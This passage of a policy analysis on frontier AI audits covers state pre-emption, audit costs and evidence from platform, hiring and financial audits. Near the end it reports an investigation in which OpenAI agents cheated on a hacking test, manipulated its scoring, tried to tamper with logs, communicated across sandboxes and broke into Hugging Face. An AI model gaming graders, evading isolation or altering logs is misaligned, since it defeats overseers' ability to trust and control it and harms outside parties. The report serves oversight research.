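The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of the clause. But the clause uses the word "new", so a state could argue that it doesn't cover obligations already in force.

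King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far because private verifiers can adapt their methods as the technology changes. A single national standard would also spare companies from following fifty different ones. These are good arguments for a federal system, but the July clause has two flaws that they don't resolve.

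The clause would cover more developers than the federal duties that would replace state law. The federal audit would apply only to developers with a model that used more than 10^26 operations, but the clause would protect anyone who builds an AI model. A company whose largest model used 6 × 10^25 operations would owe no federal audit, and California couldn't require one either. AB 1's lower threshold would therefore have no effect on the developers it adds. Officials couldn't fix this by lowering the federal threshold.

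The clause's timing is also flawed, because it has no delayed start, while large developers would have up to a year after enactment to adopt a federal framework. If the bill became law in March 2027 and courts read the clause as the sponsors intend, California might have to stop enforcing its framework rules a year before the federal ones began. Congress could fix this by adding one sentence that keeps each state duty in force until its federal replacement starts.

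The clause hasn't become law, so for now developers have to plan for all three state laws. Kelley reported in August that Subramanyam was pushing for a September committee vote, but LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee that month. The November revision may change the clause, if the bill survives the end of this Congress.

Mutual recognition, in which governments accept one another's audits, is a milder solution than pre-emption. Regulators in the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and Brazil already do this for medical devices. One approved organization audits a manufacturer's quality system against a shared set of requirements and any extra ones each country has. Every regulator receives the report and makes its own decision.

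A similar system for AI could begin with the facts that every government needs, such as whether a developer ran its promised tests and who can copy its weights. Judgments about how much risk is acceptable would be harder to share, because the FRONTIER Act weighs a model's benefits against its dangers and other laws may not. Recognition also creates safety risks. If five governments rely on one auditor, they all repeat that auditor's mistakes. Developers will also look for the most lenient auditor the system accepts. Governments could reduce these risks by repeating a small sample of the work themselves.

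### How to tell that a threshold is wrong

Evidence that a threshold is too high has to come from developers below it. They generally don't have to report incidents, so a lack of reports doesn't show that their models are safe. Officials could test perhaps ten exempt models a year. If three of them gave as much help with a dangerous pathogen as a typical covered model, the law would be missing a good part of the risk. A serious incident involving an exempt developer would be stronger evidence, but it would come only after people had been harmed.

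A threshold may be too low if audits of the smallest covered developers keep finding nothing important that public reports hadn't already shown. Clean audits alone wouldn't prove this, because auditors might be missing problems or the audits might be keeping companies careful. Officials would also want independent tests showing that these developers' models lack dangerous abilities. Likewise, a second regime's audit is probably unnecessary if its auditors examine the same controls for three years and find nothing the first auditors missed.

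Developers may also try to stay below a threshold. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) shows that French companies cluster just below 50 employees, the size at which many extra labor duties begin. If a surprising number of AI models were trained with between 9 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations, developers would probably be doing the same. Outsiders can't currently check this, and if Kaplan is right, their estimates of training compute are often too high. Every developer above 10^25 operations could report its training totals to officials in confidence, which would cost very little because the companies already have the figures.

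## What audits cost developers

The auditor's fee may be less than half of what an audit costs a developer. Employees have to find records and answer questions, engineers have to give the auditor access to the models, and lawyers want to read documents before the auditor does. If a model can't go on sale until the audit is finished, the developer also loses revenue, and that loss can exceed all the other costs combined.

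### Fees and other burdens

Brundage and colleagues give rough prices for their AI Assurance Levels, which run from a few weeks' limited review to continuous verification.

| Level | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 for several weeks to a few months |
| AAL-2 | $1 million or more for several months |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year |

The paper describes these as loose estimates with "very high uncertainty." In January 2026 auditors had run only early pilots of AAL-1, so the prices for the highest levels are guesses about services that didn't exist. Several contributors work for organizations that test AI systems, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they should know what testing costs, but they also have some interest in lawmakers finding it affordable.

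The Illinois audit doesn't exactly match any of these levels. It could cost less than AAL-1 because the auditor doesn't have to test a model, or more because the auditor has to examine a whole company's compliance.

Suppose a developer with $500 million in revenue undergoes an AAL-2 audit. In the table below, the fee comes from Brundage and colleagues and the other figures are illustrative.

| Burden | Assumption | Cost |
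|---|---|---|
| Auditor's fee | Lowest AAL-2 estimate | $1,000,000 |
| Staff time | 30 employees spend 40 hours each, at $400 an hour | $480,000 |
| Preparing records | Two full-time employees at $250,000 a year | $500,000 |
| Computing for tests | 20,000 chip-hours at $2 | $40,000 |
| Lawyers | 300 hours at $1,000 | $300,000 |
| Delay | None, because releases don't wait for the auditor | $0 |
| Total | | $2,320,000 |

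The estimate of staff cost is probably too low, because a scarce specialist's time is worth more than their pay. If only six people at the company know how to test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and an audit takes 40 hours from each, the company loses 240 hours of that testing. NetChoice's objection that compliance takes money away from research is strongest for specialists' time, because the company can't quickly hire more of them. It could cover most of the other items by spending more.

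The estimated cost of preparing records, by contrast, is probably too high, because a careful company would keep many of these records anyway and needs to design its filing system only once.

Computing could become the largest cost, though it looks trivial here. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have enough computing power to run their own tests, and think more may be appropriate as the stakes rise. An auditor who needed a million chip-hours to look for hidden abilities would use $2 million worth of computing, twice the fee.

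The cost of legal exposure is harder to estimate. Developers will count the risk that a bad report leads to a fine or a lawsuit as a cost. But if the company broke the law, the fine results from the violation and shouldn't count against the audit. The time lawyers spend on defensive wording or on disputing harmless deviations is a cost of the audit.

### Cost as a share of revenue

For a company at the Illinois threshold of $500 million in yearly revenue, a $1 million audit costs 0.2% of revenue and a $5 million audit costs 1%. The share is much smaller for the market leaders and much larger for small companies.

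| Yearly revenue | $600,000 audit | $1 million audit | $5 million audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 0.003% | 0.005% | 0.025% |
| $500 million | 0.12% | 0.2% | 1% |
| $80 million | 0.75% | 1.25% | 6.25% |
| $17 million | 3.5% | 5.9% | 29% |

The last row is roughly the average yearly revenue of a developer that just meets the revenue test for the FRONTIER Act's "large" tier, $50 million over 36 months. A $1 million audit would take 5.9% of that revenue but at most about 0.3% of the developer's AI spending, because the tier also requires at least $1 billion in AI spending over the same 36 months, or about $333 million a year. Spending is the better comparison for such a company because investors are paying for both the research and the audit.

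The FRONTIER Act's "very large" tier starts at $5 billion in revenue over the same period, or about $1.7 billion a year. Continuous review at $5 million a year would cost about 0.3% of that. These fees are therefore a weak reason not to audit the largest developers, even if the estimates are several times too low.

### When an audit pays for itself

An audit breaks even when the reduction in the yearly probability of harm equals the audit's yearly cost divided by the loss the harm would cause. If the loss would be $1 billion, a $5 million audit would need to lower the probability by 0.5 percentage points, the $2.32 million audit above by 0.23 points, and a $600,000 audit by 0.06 points.

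To pay for itself, a $5 million audit must lower the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss by at least half a percentage point, which may be hard to achieve. If a developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing such a loss, the audit has to cut that chance in half. If the chance is only 0.3%, the audit can't pay for itself on this harm even if it removes the risk completely. Expensive audits therefore make sense mainly where the harm could be far above $1 billion or the existing risk is fairly high.

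The Illinois act also counts an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people as a catastrophe. US transport officials value a prevented death at roughly $13 million, which puts the loss from 50 deaths at about $650 million. To justify its cost on that basis, a $5 million audit would need to lower the yearly chance of such an event by about 0.8 percentage points.

The calculation leaves out a good deal:

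- Delay, which can cost more than the fee.
- The government's own costs. O’Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, cite an estimate of $7.5 million to $15 million a year for a standards board in an early version of a California bill on chatbots for children.
- Smaller benefits, such as a security flaw that the auditor happens to find, or a customer who buys because of the report.
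- The harm from a mistaken clean report, if people then rely on an unsafe model.
- Precautions the developer would have taken without an auditor, which the audit can't claim as a benefit.

A developer bears nearly all the cost of an audit, while most of the benefit goes to the people it protects from harm. A developer can therefore have good commercial reasons to refuse an audit that is worthwhile for the public.

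Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to check the formula's result against past cases. The formula is still useful because anyone who uses it must state how much they think an audit reduces risk, and others can then judge whether that estimate is plausible.

### How delay can outweigh fees

If a new model would earn $2 billion a year, each week of delay in releasing it costs the developer about $38 million. That would pay for more than seven years of continuous review at $5 million a year.

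| Length of the wait | Revenue forgone |
|---|---|
| None, as under the Illinois audit | $0 |
| One week | $38 million |
| 45 days | $247 million |
| 60 days | $329 million |
| 120 days | $658 million |

These figures are upper estimates for many releases, because customers usually keep paying for the old model while they wait. If the old model earns $1.5 billion a year and the new one would add $500 million, a week's delay costs the developer about $10 million in revenue. The lost profit is smaller, since running the model also costs money. If customers buy from a rival in the meantime, the developer loses their money, but the customers still get an AI model.

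But delay can also cost more than the table shows. A customer who moves to a rival may never come back. A rival's next release may also make the developer's model obsolete on the same date whether or not its launch was delayed, so the developer can't always make up the lost weeks later. People who would have benefited from the new model lose out too, and the developer's accounts don't include their loss.

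US environmental reviews also take a long time relative to their cost. O'Keefe and Frazier cite 2014 figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress. The environmental impact statements that federal agencies must prepare for major projects cost between $250,000 and $2 million each, close to the estimated price of an AAL-1 or AAL-2 audit. They took an average of 1,675 days, or more than four and a half years.

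A review that doesn't block a release can therefore be long and thorough without costing the developer much, but one that does block a release has to reduce risk much more to justify its cost. If a developer forgoes $329 million during a 60-day wait, the wait would have to cut the chance of a $1 billion loss by 33 percentage points to break even, which is implausible for almost any model. For a $100 billion loss, the cut would have to be 0.33 points, which is conceivable for a model with strong biological skills. The cost of delay is another reason to reserve mandatory waits for irreversible steps.

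When a review blocks release, an auditor with a higher fee can cost the developer less overall by finishing sooner. In this example, paying an extra $2 million to finish a week sooner would save the developer $36 million. Auditors can also shorten the delay by testing unfinished versions of the model while the developer runs its own tests. A 60-day review might then hold up the release for only ten days, at a cost of about $55 million. The finished model may behave differently, so the auditors would still have to repeat the most important tests on it.

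Dario Amodei has proposed that developers wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This would mainly delay research, since a company could presumably sell the model in the meantime. The delay might matter more to a leading developer than losing a few weeks of sales, but nobody outside the company can easily estimate its financial cost.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley record

The best evidence on the cost of a new audit requirement comes from accounting. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404(a) requires managers of public companies to assess their own controls over financial reporting each year. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to attest to that assessment, though smaller companies and many newly public ones are exempt. The auditor requirement is quite similar to the one in Illinois, where an auditor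 must assess a developer's internal controls.

GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) examined 98 companies that lost their exemption from auditor attestation. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they lost it. Fees had already risen by $80,000 the year before, as some companies prepared early, and they rose by another $47,000 the year after. GAO warns that the sample doesn't represent all companies and that auditors don't charge for the attestation separately, so the increase only approximates its cost.

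Companies also pay for their own staff and software. GAO's analysis of an older survey suggests that auditors' fees made up almost half of the total cost of complying with section 404. If AI audits followed the same pattern, a $1 million fee would mean a total of a little over $2 million.

Larger companies spend more on compliance, but far less as a share of revenue. In a 2023 survey that GAO cites, companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on internal compliance, and those above $10 billion spent about $1.8 million. At those averages, a company with $2 billion in revenue would spend roughly 0.06% of it, and one with $20 billion about 0.009%. A small biotechnology company told GAO that losing its exemption would double its audit fees to $1 million and add $400,000 in internal costs.

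Economists have studied this burden by comparing companies on either side of the exemption threshold, $75 million in publicly held shares. Using the fact that companies below the threshold could delay compliance, Iliev (2010) found in *The Effect of SOX Section 404* that section 404 made reported earnings more conservative but imposed real costs, and on balance reduced the market value of small companies. In a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Jenny McCallen and three other accounting professors estimate that attestation raised audit fees by 50% and general overhead by 25% for companies near the threshold between 2004 and 2015.

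Some of the harm from audits doesn't depend on a company's size. Allen (2025) told a House subcommittee that section 404(b) may lead young companies to invest less in innovation and to produce less of it. An exemption based only on size could therefore leave out some of the companies that audits harm most. A young AI lab might also innovate less if its few senior researchers had to spend a month with auditors.

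Costs don't reliably fall with practice, either. Regulators expected attestation to become cheaper from its second year, but McCallen and her colleagues found no early decline. Costs dipped in 2009 and 2010, then returned to roughly their old level when regulators began scrutinizing auditors' work on controls more closely. One board member told GAO that auditors at a company had spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that fees had grown from about $900,000 to $3 million. The regulator replied that its standard hadn't changed since 2007. Complying with an AI audit law could similarly become more expensive without anyone amending the law, if auditors started collecting more evidence to protect themselves.

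The US securities regulator, the SEC, proposed in May 2026 to exempt another 1,596 companies from attestation, about 60% of those that now need it. The proposal would raise the main threshold from $700 million in publicly held shares to $2 billion. At the SEC's 2019 estimate of $210,000 per company, this would save about $335 million a year. The SEC also cites yearly estimates from $100,000 to $759,000 per company, though the highest includes start-up costs. It expects larger companies to pay more than smaller ones. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objects that the proposal would make audits without attestation the default for about 81% of the domestic companies the SEC analyzed.

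Fewer than 6% of exempt companies volunteered for attestation in 2024. Most evidently think it isn't worth the money, but the SEC cautions that they may ignore benefits to others, such as greater investor confidence.

The benefits of auditor attestation may be substantial. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimates that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. Over the same period, weaker performance at companies that failed to report and fix weak controls cost them $719 million, nearly twice the savings. Their share prices were also slow to reflect the problems, which delayed a $935 million fall in market value. However, McCallen and her colleagues found no sign that attestation made accounts more reliable.

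Section 404(b) is an imperfect comparison for AI audits because it added work to audits that companies already had, by firms that already knew them. Frontier AI auditors will mostly start from nothing, so the first AI audits will probably cost more than these fee increases. But the companies that struggled under section 404 were tiny compared with the developers that Illinois covers, so the accounting evidence is a good reason to exempt only small companies.

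### The dispute over EU estimates

People argued about the cost of the EU's AI Act before it became law. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated that cost for the European Commission in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. According to DataGuidance's *EU*, they put the cost of compliance at 17% of total investment in AI.

For a high-risk AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, 17% would be about €29,000. The Commission estimated €6,000 to €7,000 for such a system, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The estimates differ partly because they rest on different assumptions about what companies would have done without the law.

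Critics estimated much higher costs by including a quality management system, the procedures a company uses to control how it designs, tests and documents its products. ITIF (2021), a technology think tank in Washington, lists this system among the act's requirements, along with technical documentation, a conformity assessment and monitoring after sale. Its Center for Data Innovation estimated that a small business with one high-risk product could pay up to €400,000. Voss (2022), a German member of the European Parliament, calculated that this sum would equal 40% of the profits of a company with €10 million in turnover and a 10% profit margin.

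The Commission rejected the €400,000 figure. An official told Tech Monitor that the critics had confused the Commission's impact assessment with a supporting study. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff said that most companies making AI already have a quality management system, so including its cost would be "misleading."

Both sides may be right about different companies. A medical device maker already has such a system, but a start-up with ten employees may have to build one. Voss's 40% also applies mainly to the first year, because a company sets up the system once and then pays less to maintain it.

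CEPS (2021), the Brussels think tank that led the original study, responded to the critics' paper after it produced headlines about a $36 billion cost to the economy. Ben Mueller, who wrote the paper, said the debate depended on what fraction of AI systems would count as high-risk. The total cost for Europe depends on that fraction too. If high-risk systems accounted for a tenth of AI spending, a 17% cost would average 1.7% across all AI spending. If they accounted for a third, the average would be nearly 6%.

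Intellera (2022) later questioned the original study's assumptions that every company breaks even and that companies building AI face the same conditions as those using it. It warned that high compliance costs could easily cripple smaller European companies.

These figures concern products such as hiring software, so they are a poor guide to the price of auditing a frontier developer. But the same disagreement will arise over frontier audits. A leading developer that already tests its models and documents its decisions would pay mainly for the auditor and for the time its staff spend presenting that work. A new competitor might have to create the tests, records and committees first. A useful estimate would give separate figures for these two kinds of developer, because an average would not be accurate for either.

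### Waiting until AI can do the work

O'Keefe and Frazier, writing for LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, propose a way to impose duties without high costs. They expect AI tools to take over much of the compliance work. A legislature could pass a law now that takes effect only once the tools are good and cheap enough, a condition they call an "automatability trigger."

Their example is a law against exporting the weights of certain models without permission. It would cover a model that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that gives an amateur substantial help in engineering a pathogen. The trigger would work as follows, with figures they offer only as illustrations:

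1. The legislature passes the law, but nobody has to comply yet.
2. The Secretary of Commerce looks for an automated tool that can tell whether the law covers a model.
3. The tool must wrongly flag at most 1% of the models that the law doesn't cover, and miss at most 1% of those it does. It must cost no more than $10,000 per model, be available to every affected company on fair terms and produce a summary that people can easily check.
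4. The law takes effect one month after the Secretary decides that such a tool exists.

The trigger caps the cost for every company, whereas thresholds for revenue or computing power only exempt some companies. It would also give software makers advance notice of a market. O'Keefe and Frazier are generally on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, so the idea may have some appeal to both sides.

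AI can already help with parts of an audit, such as running standard tests, attacking a model to find weaknesses and drafting reports. It can't guard a data center, and some tests need people. Better tools also don't shorten a fixed waiting period. Brundage and colleagues think automation could make audits cheaper, but that auditors may need to spend the savings on more computing as the risks grow.

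O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge the main risk, that models may become dangerous before the tools are ready. Their $10,000 limit is a thirtieth of $300,000, the lowest estimate for an AAL-1 audit, although the tool would assess something much narrower. A price that started at $300,000 and halved every year would take about five years to reach $10,000.

The 1% limit on missed models could cause an even longer wait. To be 95% confident that a tool missed no more than 1% of dangerous models, a tester would have to try it on about 300 of them without a miss. Far fewer than 300 frontier models exist. Researchers could create test cases by altering existing models, but the Secretary would have to decide whether the altered models resembled real dangerous ones closely enough.

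The trigger also gives developers mixed incentives. Frontier developers are among the companies best able to build the tool, but building it would bring the law into force against them. Independent software makers wouldn't have that conflict, but they couldn't be sure of having customers until the law took effect.

An automatability trigger would solve a fairly small problem for the largest developers, since they can already afford the estimated fees. It makes more sense for smaller companies, where cost is one of the main objections to requiring audits. Legislators could require audits of the largest developers now and use a trigger to decide when to require them of smaller ones.

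Automation could save large developers far more by shortening delays than by reducing fees. If better tools cut a mandatory review from 60 days to ten, a developer whose model earns $2 billion a year would keep about $274 million in revenue. O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest that companies using approved tools properly could face fewer inspections, or could start with a legal presumption that they complied. These benefits would encourage adoption, but they should go only to companies that give the tools complete and honest information.

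### The missing figures

The most important missing figure is the actual price of a completed audit. Brundage and colleagues offer estimates, and NetChoice warned Illinois legislators about "potentially expensive" audits without naming a sum. A useful cost record would also include:

- how many hours the developer's staff spent, and how many of those came from safety specialists
- how much computing the tests used
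- how many days the audit delayed a release
- how the cost of the second audit compared with the first
- how much the developer already spent on the same tests and records

In accounting, more than 20 years after Sarbanes-Oxley, GAO still had to infer the cost of attestation from changes in total fees because auditors didn't report it separately. The cost of AI audits in Illinois may be just as hard to determine, since the state's list of what an audit report must contain doesn't include the fee or the hours worked. Officials could ask for both in confidence at almost no cost to the developer.

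The six companies that promised the White House to hire auditors could supply the first real cost figures in 2027, but they are not obliged to publish them. Without those figures, legislators will probably have to rely on estimates from people who sell audits and companies that would have to buy them.

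## Whether repeated audits find and correct problems

An audit makes an AI developer safer only if the auditor finds problems and the company then fixes them. As a rough formula,

share of problems removed = share that auditors find × share of those that the company fixes.

If auditors find 60% of the problems and the company fixes 70% of those, the audit removes 42%.

No developer has yet gone through the yearly audit that Illinois will require. The closest evidence comes from audits of online platforms, hiring software and company accounts, and from a few outside reviews of AI developers.

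### Yearly audits of the largest online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gives a separate opinion on compliance with each obligation, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Each opinion should rest on "reasonable assurance", which the EU's audit rules, in the copy published by Lexaris, describe as high but not absolute confidence that the audit hasn't missed any misstatements. If the auditor finds a flaw, it normally recommends a remedy and a timeframe. The platform must then publish a report on what it will change, or why it won't, which Illinois doesn't require of AI developers.

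KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the first two rounds.

| | 2024 round | 2025 round |
|---|---|---|
| Services with published audits | 19 | 23 |
| Services with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
| Obligations judged positive | 72% | 79% |
| Obligations judged positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Obligations judged negative | 11% | 6% |

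Nearly every service fails overall because a single negative finding makes the overall opinion negative. The results for individual obligations are more informative, and the share of negative opinions on these almost halved. It fell from about 26% to 5% for manipulative design, and to zero for recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see. But it rose from 15% to 43% for the duty to tell people promptly what the platform decided about content they had reported.

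This is weaker evidence of progress than it seems. KPMG audits some of these platforms, so it has an interest in showing that the audits work. The group of services also changed between rounds. The percentages for obligations exclude all cases where the auditor reached no conclusion, so they improve if an auditor stops judging an area where a platform was doing badly.

X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, gave negative opinions on how X assessed and reduced the risks its service creates for society. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that X declined to carry out FTI's related recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO gave no conclusion on any obligation that the European Commission was investigating.

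### What the platforms changed

Google's second audit gives the clearest count of corrections. Its auditor, EY, examined 352 obligations across five services and made 21 negative findings. According to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2025), the company had already fixed 18 of them:

- It fixed 11 while the audit was under way, and nine of those related to the first year's audit.
- It fixed seven more after the period that the audit covered.

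Those nine cases are the best evidence here that a second audit adds something to the first. Problems from the first year had lasted into the second, and EY's second audit confirmed that Google had dealt with them, whereas a single audit would have produced only a promise to do so.

Many of the findings were minor, however. Google Maps had published one set of terms in only three of the EU's 24 official languages, and 24 of YouTube's 33 policies were missing in at least one of them. Amazon's *Audit Implementation Report* (2025) says that none of its auditor's findings affected customers' ability to shop safely, which, if true, means that fixing them did little to improve safety.

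Meta put more than 40 people on its first audit, and they spent over 20,000 hours on it (Meta, 2024), about four times the staff time assumed in the illustrative AI audit above. The auditor made five findings that required changes at Facebook and Instagram, or one for every 4,000 hours. Meta had fixed two of the problems by April 2024, months before it published the audit. It had not given enough information about why it took down certain advertisements, and Facebook Dating users couldn't turn off recommendations based on their activity. Meta doesn't explain whether the auditor or its own staff noticed these problems first, so the audit may be only partly responsible for the fixes.

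Companies seem most willing to fix problems that take little effort. X's *DSA Audit Implementation Report* (2024) records that X repaired a faulty form that European authorities use to report content, at about the same time as it rejected FTI's advice on larger risks. Pornhub hasn't corrected the problem FTI found with its protection of minors. It has refused to check the age of every visitor, arguing that this would push people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that FTI rejected that argument in the third round of audits, which platforms were still publishing in December 2026, and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

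### What the platforms' auditors left out

Researchers who read the first audits closely were disappointed. In *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) objects most strongly to the provisions that auditors didn't assess. EY skipped 14 provisions at Facebook because the Commission was investigating Facebook's compliance with them and might hold evidence EY hadn't seen. Holznagel finds no legal basis for this and argues that an audit should matter most where a regulator already suspects a violation.

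Later events support him. In the first round of audits, auditors gave no opinion on how AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace, handled its main risks. According to datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*, the Commission itself later found that the company's system for detecting illegal products didn't work properly and that sellers could easily get around its checks by listing a product in the wrong category. It fined the company €550 million.

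Auditors also let companies define their own duties. Platforms may not use profiling to target advertisements at users they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared four first-round audits in *Beyond the Checkbox* and found that Meta's auditor judged this by the age a user had entered. A 12-year-old who entered 25 would count as an adult, so Meta could target advertisements at that child and still pass. According to Holznagel, EY never disputed the company's reading of the law in its Facebook audit.

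The criticism applies with more force to Illinois, where the act itself makes the company's own framework the main standard.

Solarova and colleagues also found that candid auditors tended to be at a disadvantage. KPMG admitted that it couldn't get enough evidence about all the changes TikTok had made to its recommender system during the year, and issued a negative opinion. EY claimed to have confirmed "with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube distinguishes minors from adults, gave no accuracy figures, and issued a positive opinion. A reader comparing the two reports would think that YouTube had the better system, but the difference may lie in what the auditors were willing to admit.

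The underlying risks have changed less than the paperwork. The European Partnership for Democracy and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe compared two rounds of the platforms' risk reports and found "no meaningful evolution" in how they deal with threats to elections and public debate (EPD's *The Digital Services Act*). The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law reviewed three rounds and doubts that the reports provide meaningful accountability in their current form, according to EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026). These are advocacy groups, and they judged the companies' reports rather than the audits, but better auditing should have led to better reports by then.

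### New York's bias audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires a narrower audit. Employers that use certain software to screen applicants must have it independently audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell applicants about the software at least 10 business days in advance. Fines start at $500, according to *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026).

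The auditor calculates the share of each group that the software selects. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the ratio is 0.8, the lowest acceptable under a common rule of thumb. Auditors therefore have a clear numerical test, which does not yet exist for frontier safety.

New York City began enforcing its law on bias audits of hiring software in July 2023. For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators then checked the websites of 391 employers. Only 18 employers, less than 5%, had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice to applicants. The researchers couldn't say how many of the others had broken the law, because it covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers largely decide for themselves whether theirs does. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, but employers with worse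 results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection is responsible for enforcing Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. In December 2025 the State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, judged its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible violations, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

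Frontier developers will find it harder to hide because they are few and well known. But they too can influence what an audit covers, because outsiders can't verify how much computing power went into a model. The gap between one violation and 17 is also a warning for Illinois. If the Attorney General's staff check only that a report has arrived, they may learn very little about the audit's quality.

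### Financial audits and misstatements

Accounting has the longest record of repeated audits. Researchers still dispute whether auditor attestation of internal controls under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act reduced misstatements, though more of the evidence suggests that it did.

Nagy's *Section 404 Compliance and Financial Reporting Quality* (2010) found that companies subject to the requirement were less likely to issue materially misstated accounts. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that exempt companies generally had to correct their accounts more often than non-exempt companies. But exempt companies are smaller and may make more mistakes for other reasons. The study by McCallen and her colleagues, which is less affected by this problem, found no benefit.

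There is better evidence on finding problems and correcting them when the two are studied separately. Bedard and Graham (2011) found that auditors, rather than the companies' own staff, discovered about three quarters of the control weaknesses that companies hadn't yet fixed. Companies also tended to rate the weaknesses as less serious than the auditors did. Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues (2008) found that accounts became more reliable after an auditor confirmed that a company had repaired its controls. Similarly, at Google, the auditor confirmed on a return visit that the repairs were real.

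Auditors still miss a lot. Rice and Weber (2012) found that, among companies that had to correct their accounts because of weak controls, only a minority had disclosed those weaknesses while the accounts were wrong. In its 2023 inspections, the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits it examined. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the average is probably better. In the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 survey of about 1,900 frauds, outside auditors detected 3% and tips led to the detection of 43%. Financial auditors aren't mainly looking for theft, but the comparison supports California's decision to protect whistleblowers.

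If decades of common standards, licensing and inspections still leave results this mixed, the first AI audits will very likely miss more.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-documented outside review at a frontier developer was an investigation of an incident, not a yearly或compliance audit. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, sent three investigators to OpenAI. They worked on its premises for six days in total, according to the opening of their report, which beSpacific (2026) reposted. OpenAI didn't pay them, and they published the report on August 26, about six weeks after the period they examined.

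In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, summarizes what they found. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task in ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. They then worked together for days to trick the scoring software into accepting the cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents, each in its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), communicated through an unauthorized message board. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and that about 700 took part in the attack.

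The outside investigators also changed the explanation for the break-in. OpenAI had reported that its agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked. If the investigators are right, locking away the answers may not prevent a repeat, because agents trying to understand and manipulate their grading could do the same thing in any test with an automatic score.

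The investigators' access was limited. OpenAI decided that the incident ran from July 7 to July 13, and the investigators mostly kept to those dates. OpenAI could also redact the report, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. Six days is also a short time for reconstructing the behavior of 1,200 agents.

A yearly compliance audit would probably not have caught the problem beforehand. Suppose the Illinois duty had already applied and an auditor had visited OpenAI in May. If the company's framework promised to isolate agents during dangerous tests, the auditor would have asked for evidence and learned that each agent ran in a separate sandbox. The agents still had separate sandboxes in July, but they communicated anyway. To find the weakness, the auditor would have had to try to get out of the sandbox, which the act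 doesn't require. If the framework promised nothing about isolation, the auditor would have had no reason to check it.

An auditor who arrived in December would have learned of the break-in from the news. They could usefully have checked whether OpenAI followed its own procedures afterward, but would probably have repeated the company's explanation of the agents' motives. Correcting that explanation required people who knew how such models behave and who read the agents' records.

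According to noze, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were fakes. Compliance auditors also rely on samples of logs, so they would need to confirm that the models under review couldn't have altered the logs.

The investigation began after the damage, so it doesn't show that event-triggered review prevents anything. It also depended on OpenAI noticing and disclosing the event. METR wants companies to log all such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst, or at least review the company's own investigation. Its *Frontier Risk Report* had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, which suggests that regular outside reviews can collect incidents too small to trigger their own investigations.

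### Outside reviews of risk assessments

Outsiders have also reviewed developers' own assessments of how dangerous their models are. Before OpenAI released the weights of its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, to find out what a malicious user might achieve. METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang reviewed the method before the release.

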